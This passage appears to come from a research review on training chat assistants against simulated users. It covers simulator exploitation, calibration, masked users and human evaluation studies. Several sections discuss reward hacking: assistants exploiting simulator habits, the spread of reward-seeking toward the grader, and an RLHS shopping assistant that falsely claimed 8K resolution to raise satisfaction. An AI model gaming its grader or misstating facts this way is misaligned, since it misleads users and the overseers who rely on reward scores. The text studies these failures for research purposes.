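The simplest defence is to raise the simulator's temperature. Zeng and colleagues' experiment supports this, though they tested it only with another simulator. In the calculation above, however, the better wording still had a 20-point advantage at a temperature of 1.0, so the assistant could still learn to use it with enough training.

A higher temperature also makes the labels noisier. If it raised the standard deviation of the scores from 0.30 to 0.36, the developer would need 71 continuations per branch instead of 49 to keep the label error at 5% for a gap of 0.10.

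Mixing simulators addresses the habits more directly. If a phrase raises the score by 0.20 with one of five simulators and lowers it by 0.05 with each of the others, it gains nothing on average. If the phrase doesn't affect the score with the other four, it still raises the average by 0.04, and if all five share the habit, mixing doesn't help. Zeng and colleagues recommend simulators built on different models, but they tested only the change in temperature. Suh and colleagues tested assistants with simulators other than the ones used in training, and their results are in the next section.

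A developer can also replace a general-purpose simulator with one built for the job, such as MIMESIS by Phan and colleagues. Agents trained with MIMESIS outperformed those trained with GPT-5.5 in tests with unfamiliar simulators. This could be because the agents trained with GPT-5.5 learned tricks specific to that model, or because MIMESIS gave its agents better practice.

### Calibrating the simulator

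Wang and colleagues instead calibrate the simulator, which means fine-tuning it on examples of user behaviour. They do this before training the assistant and then leave the simulator unchanged. They justify it with a bound on how far a policy's simulated reward can be from its reward with real users:

$$|J_{\text{real}}-J_{\text{sim}}|\le R_{\max}\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(H-i)\,\delta_i$$

$J$ is the policy's expected total reward over $H$ turns, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one turn. $\delta_i$ measures how much the distribution of the simulator's messages at turn $i$ differs from that of real users' messages. It ranges from 0 if the distributions are identical to 2 if they do not overlap. Early differences count most because they affect every later turn. If $\delta$ is the same at every turn, the sum is $3\delta$ for two turns and $15\delta$ for five.

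This quadratic growth requires a reward at every turn. If only the final result earns a reward, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments, each $\delta_i$ counts once and the bound grows in proportion to the number of turns. The bound also applies to a fixed policy, but training changes the policy and with it the conversations in which $\delta_i$ is measured. A policy that exploits the simulator has moved towards conversations where the simulator's replies differ from people's in ways that raise the policy's reward. A simulator that was accurate on average before training may therefore be inaccurate in the conversations the trained policy produces.

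Calibration brought the document score from 26.1 back up to 34.6, clearly more than chance would explain. In mathematics, the gain of 2.2 points over the prompted simulator is within the variation between runs. The evidence that calibration made the simulator more realistic is weaker, because the tests also used simulated users and the fine-tuning examples came from a larger language model, Qwen3-235B, playing the user with access to the correct answers. The calibrated simulator has therefore learned to behave like that model, and a policy could exploit that model's habits in turn.

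A policy can also keep exploiting the same weaknesses in a simulator that never changes. Long and colleagues retrain their simulated client alongside the coach, so a trick that works in one round may fail in the next. However, the coach had a large advantage only with the kind of client it had trained with.

### Users who leave things out

If simulated users are too informative, a developer might make them harder to understand. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Not Every User Says It All* by replacing some of the simulated user's sentences with "[inaudible]" before the agent read them. The user didn't know which sentences were missing. The user's goal and knowledge stayed the same, so only the loss of information could make the task harder.

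The researchers trained Qwen3.5 models with GRPO, some with complete messages and others with each sentence masked with a probability of 20% or 40%. The table gives the success rates of the 4-billion-parameter agents on τ²-bench's retail tasks and on ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks.

| Training user | τ²-bench, complete test messages | τ²-bench, 40% masked | ToolWOZ, complete test messages | ToolWOZ, 40% masked |
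|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete messages | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| 40% masked | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |

Training with masked users did not make the agents better at serving such users. Mixing complete and masked conversations or increasing the masking gradually did not help either, once Bao and colleagues allowed for variation between runs. Three runs of one configuration differed by as much as 6.1 points.

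When told that the user's message might be incomplete, the agent asked five times as often after a masked message, but its success rate hardly changed. Bao and colleagues then branched 150 conversations at points where the masking had apparently removed a needed detail. One well-timed request recovered far more than asking after every masked message.

Masked users did help under a different training method, STAGPO. The agent writes down what the task needs and what is still missing, and training compares turns from different attempts that reached the same situation. In ToolWOZ, a 2-billion-parameter agent trained this way with masked users succeeded in 76.8% of tasks with 40% masking, compared with 72.0% with GRPO. But STAGPO agents trained with complete messages served masked users at least as well as GRPO agents trained with masked messages. The benefit therefore seems to come more from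 working out which turn helped than from the difficult users.

These results concern missing information and provide little evidence about whether masking prevents exploitation. The simulated user keeps the same habits, such as politeness and patience, while the agent reads less of each message. In an exploratory test, Bao and colleagues also trained agents with two simulators, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. After four passes through the data, each agent did better with its own simulator, by 3.9 and 8.8 points, but after eight passes the order had reversed. An advantage with the training simulator therefore doesn't always grow with more training, although a simple account of exploitation would predict that it does.

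### Variety and the judge

Varied users could also encourage reward-seeking, in which the model works out what the grader will reward and does that. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for how traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in every environment, including reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, where enough variety lets reward-seeking take over even if it is very rare at the start.

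Suppose one reply in 1,000 uses a trick that works on only one simulator, and one in a million uses reward-seeking, which works on all of them. Each time either strategy pays off, training multiplies its odds by the same small factor. With one simulator, both grow equally fast and the trick remains far more common. With ten simulators, the trick pays off only a tenth as often, while reward-seeking pays off as often as before. By the time the trick's odds have roughly doubled, those of reward-seeking have grown about 2,000-fold, and reward-seeking becomes the more common strategy.

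Evidence that reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a training run without safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader favored one behavior and its users or developers another, and later versions followed the grader's preference more. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test with the open model Olmo 3 and found no such effect. Both compare earlier and later stages of training, so neither tests the effect of variety.

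If a developer uses ten simulators but only one judge in branched training, the judge is the only thing all the conversations share. If the prediction holds, some of the pressure on the assistant to exploit the simulator would become pressure to please that judge. Varying the judges too would reduce that pressure, and so would using a program to check the final result where the task allows, as Zeng and colleagues do with their databases.

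## Whether the gains hold with real people

Varying the simulators and judges may reduce exploitation, but it doesn't show whether the trained assistant helps people. Neither does another test with the training simulator, even on new tasks, because the score combines the assistant's value to real users with the simulator's bias, and training can raise either one. Suh and colleagues trained two assistants that scored 88.5 and 88.7 out of 100 with the simulator used to train the first, but people who compared them preferred the second 57% of the time.

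### Three better tests

The cheapest alternative is to test with a second simulator, which can expose habits peculiar to the first, as GPT-4.1 did when Zeng and colleagues used it to test their customer-service agents. But language models share many habits. Zhou and colleagues found that simulated users gave uniformly more positive feedback than people, and that more capable models weren't necessarily more faithful users. Absolute scores also depend heavily on the simulator. The agent that Phan and colleagues tested succeeded more often with leading models as users than with people, but its success rate with two small Qwen models was about 15 points lower than with people.

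Recorded human tasks are stronger evidence because the requests and conversation history come from real users. But nobody answers the assistant's reply, so a good clarifying question gets little credit.

Tests with live users give the best evidence, although a paid participant with an assigned topic differs from someone who needs help with their own task, such as writing a cover letter. Suh and colleagues ran all three kinds of test on the same assistants.

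### Changing only the simulator

They trained several copies of Qwen2.5-3B, a small assistant model, with the same judges and settings but different simulated users. All four main simulators are versions of one 14-billion-parameter Qwen model:

- **Basic role-play** uses a prompt adapted from CollabLLM and writes all the user's messages.
- **Real openings** uses the same prompt, but each conversation starts with a real WildChat user's first message.
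- **Personas** adds a randomly drawn persona to the real opening.
- **Fine-tuned** learned from the user's side of about 269,000 WildChat conversations. It also starts from real openings.

The training method was again GRPO. The assistant held five conversations from each opening, each with at most five exchanges, and two judge models scored each conversation as a whole. GRPO uses no preference pairs, so the experiment tests simulated users as training partners, not branch labels. But in both GRPO and preference training on branched conversations, the simulated user's later messages help determine which early replies are favored.

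Each assistant then talked to all four simulators and to a fifth, which Suh and colleagues had fine-tuned on separate WildChat conversations. Columns show the training user and rows show the test user. The 95% intervals extend at most 0.4 points either way.

| Test user | Untrained | Basic role-play | Real openings | Personas | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
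| Real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the basic role-play simulator gained 20 points when tested with that simulator, but only 12 with the fine-tuned ones. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator gained at least 20 points with all five simulators.

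Suh and colleagues take this as a sign that role-play training optimizes for behaviour specific to the simulator. The first row gives some reason to doubt that exploiting the simulator was the main problem. An assistant that had learned to exploit the basic role-player should beat the others when that simulator plays the user, but the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator did just as well. Lack of practice with vague or uninformative users would also explain the pattern.

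The gap also widened in longer conversations with the fine-tuned user. Suh and colleagues compared the assistants trained with real openings and with the fine-tuned simulator. The gap between their scores stayed about the same at every length with the role-playing user. With the fine-tuned user, both scored lower in longer conversations, and the role-play-trained assistant's score fell faster. Part of the decline may come from the tasks, since users with harder problems probably write more messages.

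### Recorded tasks from real users

WildBench contains 1,024 tasks from held-out WildChat conversations. The assistant reads a real conversation up to the user's last message and writes the next reply. Three judge models, none of them used in training, then check the reply against a list of about 11 requirements. The last column shows how often each assistant met more requirements than the untrained one, with ties counted as half a win. Its 95% intervals extend up to 2.7 points either way.

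| Training user | Requirements met | Wins against untrained |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 51.1% | – |
| Basic role-play | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Real openings | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Personas, newer 14B model | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| Personas, newer 32B model | 59.2% | 63.3% |
| Fine-tuned, 7B | 60.7% | 67.9% |
| Fine-tuned, 14B | 61.5% | 68.4% |
| Fine-tuned, 32B | 64.8% | 75.0% |
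| No simulator, real conversations | 61.0% | 67.9% |

Real openings account for 3.0 points of the 7.9-point gap between basic role-play and the 14B fine-tuned simulator. The other 4.9 points come from the later messages.

Using a larger model as the role-player didn't significantly improve the assistant trained with it. Using a larger fine-tuned simulator did, mostly between 14B and 32B parameters, and even the 7B simulator produced a better assistant than the 32B role-player. Each row comes from a single training run, so the intervals don't include variation between runs. But the ranking in the main comparison was the same when Suh and colleagues repeated it with a 1.5B-parameter assistant.

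Naous and colleagues used the same 1.5-billion-parameter assistant and found a much smaller advantage for fine-tuning the simulator. With the same external judge supplying the rewards, the assistant met 39.8% of the requirements after training with a prompted simulator and 40.6% after training with a fine-tuned one. In the closest comparison from Suh and colleagues, where both simulators also start from real openings, the figures are 37.8% and 42.9%. The projects differ in the simulators' size, the timing of the rewards and the test judges, and any of these could explain the smaller gap.

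The assistant in the last row of the table learned from real conversations one reply at a time, without a simulated user, and did as well as the one trained with the 14B fine-tuned simulator. WildBench favours single-reply training because it also tests one reply at a time. In simulated conversations, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher. But the study with people didn't include the single-reply assistant, so the only evidence that simulating later turns improves on ordinary single-reply training comes from simulated users.

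Training with the fine-tuned simulator might also resemble single-reply training more than it seems to. Suh and colleagues found that the role-players almost never ended a conversation, while the fine-tuned simulator usually detected when the real user had stopped. If the user may leave after any reply, each reply has to be useful on its own. That would make the assistant better at single replies and less inclined to ask questions, but Suh and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

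### The study with 283 people

Suh and colleagues then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Each participant chose a topic, answered some preparatory questions and exchanged at least five messages with two anonymous assistants side by side. After every message, they picked the better reply and explained why, and the conversation continued from that reply. At least 90 people compared each pair of assistants.

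| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Basic role-play against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Fine-tuned against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Fine-tuned against basic role-play | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the basic role-player brought no detectable improvement with real people, although it raised the simulated score by 20 points. The interval still allows a small improvement, and it overlaps with the WildBench interval for the same comparison, 52.7% to 58.1%. The cross-simulator test ranked the assistants correctly but would have misled a developer about the size of the gain, because the role-play-trained assistant scored 12 points above the untrained one even with the fine-tuned users. That test used the same judges as training, so some of the 12 points may come from replies that the judges scored highly but people would not prefer.

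Participants often described the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator as personal and attentive to context, though some found it too long. They found the one trained with the role-player thorough but stiff and full of bullet points. The only role-player in the study was the basic one, the weakest of the three on WildBench, so the study doesn't show whether real openings or personas would have improved the results with people.

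### The study with 201 people

Wu and colleagues also trained with a role-playing simulator, but their assistant, CollabLLM, did better with people. They recruited 201 people for the same three kinds of writing and gave each person the original Llama-3.1-8B, the same model prompted to ask questions, or CollabLLM. Participants exchanged at least eight messages with the assistant, rated the interaction after every three messages, and rated the finished document at the end.

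Wu and colleagues report that CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4% compared with the original Llama. The 17.6% seems to mean percentage points, since 56.9% of CollabLLM's users rated their document "very good", compared with 39.3% of the original model's users. These shares are consistent with about 60 people per group, which would put the 95% interval for the difference at roughly zero to 35 points. The share who rated their document at least "good" hardly differed, at 91.4% for CollabLLM and 88.5% for the original model.

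Some participants liked that CollabLLM's questions made them think of new things. But one complained that it "asked me to repeat information I had already given it", and a user of the prompted model had a similar complaint. A simulated user can answer the same question repeatedly without frustration, so training may do little to discourage repeated questions.

The study's rules also favoured an assistant that asks questions. Participants had prepared notes on their topic and were instructed to answer the assistant's questions and not to paste in all their notes at once. They also had to complete eight exchanges, so the study couldn't show whether questions make people quit.

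### Do the two studies disagree?

The two studies differ in almost everything except the simulator's prompt and the kinds of writing in the test.

| | Wu and colleagues | Suh and colleagues, basic role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated user | GPT-4o-mini with the target text or problem | Qwen2.5-14B with a short summary of the user's aim |
| Reward | Task success, brevity and interactivity | Helpfulness of the conversation |
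| Assistant | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-3B |
| Training method | DPO or PPO, with simulated futures for each reply | GRPO on whole conversations |
| Training tasks | Documents, code and mathematics | General chat |
| Human judgment | Ratings from 1 to 10, one assistant per person | Choice between two replies at every turn |

The data make a few explanations less likely. The type of writing can't explain the difference because Suh and colleagues followed Wu and colleagues' protocol. A more capable role-player probably doesn't explain it either, given the results for larger models, although Suh and colleagues didn't test GPT-4o-mini. Asking more questions isn't enough by itself, since the prompted Llama also asked questions but received lower ratings than CollabLLM and took users more time than the original model did.

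The reward, the assistant, the training method and the training tasks all changed together, so it isn't possible to separate their effects. CollabLLM's reward may have helped because it compared the finished document with a target text, while general judges may reward thorough, well-structured replies. An 8-billion-parameter model may also make better use of a user's answers than a 3-billion-parameter one.

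The way people judged the assistants could matter just as much. For example, one assistant might ask which job the cover letter is for while the other writes a generic letter. In Suh and colleagues' study, a participant who prefers the letter continues from there, so nobody sees whether the question would have led to a better one. Wu and colleagues' participants stayed with one assistant and rated the result. Their ratings of the original Llama declined between the sixth and ninth exchanges, beyond the five that Suh and colleagues required. A study that stops earlier would miss part of CollabLLM's advantage.

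Chance could also explain much of the difference, since a small benefit from role-play training would fit both sets of results. Suh and colleagues have released their trained assistants, so another team could test them in Wu and colleagues' rating study. If the role-play-trained assistant then beat the untrained one, the method of judging would probably be the reason for the disagreement.

### Short continuations from real conversations

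Suh and colleagues suggest keeping simulated conversations closer to reality by starting from a point in a real conversation and simulating only a few turns. The idea comes from reinforcement learning with learned models of an environment, where short simulations from real situations keep errors from building up.

A fine-tuned simulator is most reliable in conversations like its training data, and each simulated message can move the conversation further from that data. If only the final result is scored and every simulated message is equally unrealistic, the error bound from the previous section is 60% lower for two simulated user messages than for five. Starting from a real conversation should also make the first simulated messages more accurate.

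Branching from real conversations and keeping the continuations short doesn't correct errors in how the simulator first reacts to the candidate turn. If the simulator always answers a clarifying question and 30% of people don't, the error is there from the first simulated message. Suh and colleagues also point out that short continuations can end before a reply's benefits appear. And the real part of the conversation contains replies from an older assistant, so the new one may rarely encounter the same situation.

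Nobody seems to have tested the full proposal with simulated users. Suh and colleagues started their simulated conversations from real opening messages only, which raised the role-play-trained assistant's WildBench result from 53.6% to 56.6%. They also tested the two extremes by training one assistant on real prefixes with no simulated turns, and another on real openings followed by up to five exchanges with the fine-tuned simulator. Both met about 61% of the requirements, which leaves open whether a mixture would beat either.

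A test would also need new descriptions of the users' aims, because Suh and colleagues summarized each aim from the complete conversation. For a branch that starts partway through, such a summary could introduce the look-ahead bias described earlier.

### The missing test of individual labels

No participant in either study experienced both branches, so neither study checked whether individual preference labels match what people would have chosen after experiencing both. Improvement in the assistant doesn't prove that most of the labels were right, because a few very helpful labels can outweigh many slightly harmful ones. A lack of improvement doesn't prove that the labels were bad either, since the assistant may have learned little from good ones.

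There is evidence that people's judgments change once they know the consequences. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on ratings from a language model acting as the customer. When the customer rated the conversation immediately, satisfaction rose during training, but the purchases became worse than buying nothing. One assistant falsely claimed that two products had 8K resolution. When the customer first saw a simulated outcome of the purchase, both satisfaction and the value of the purchases rose. A study with people also favoured the second method.

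Sometimes the consequences of an assistant's advice appear only after the conversation ends. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), people rated assistants' replies again after 44 hours on average, and some changed their ratings because they had tried the advice. A job applicant may learn only weeks later whether an application letter led to an interview.

Researchers could test the labels directly by having each participant complete both branches in random order and then choose between the results. What people learn in the first branch would help them in the second, but the random order would spread that advantage evenly. With 400 participants, the share of labels that match their choices would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. At the 10 dollars per conversation that Wu and colleagues paid, the 800 conversations would cost 8,000 dollars.

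The result would need careful interpretation because luck also affects real conversations. If real users' outcomes had the same gap of 0.10 and standard deviation of 0.30 as in the earlier example, even perfect labels would match only about 59% of people's choices.
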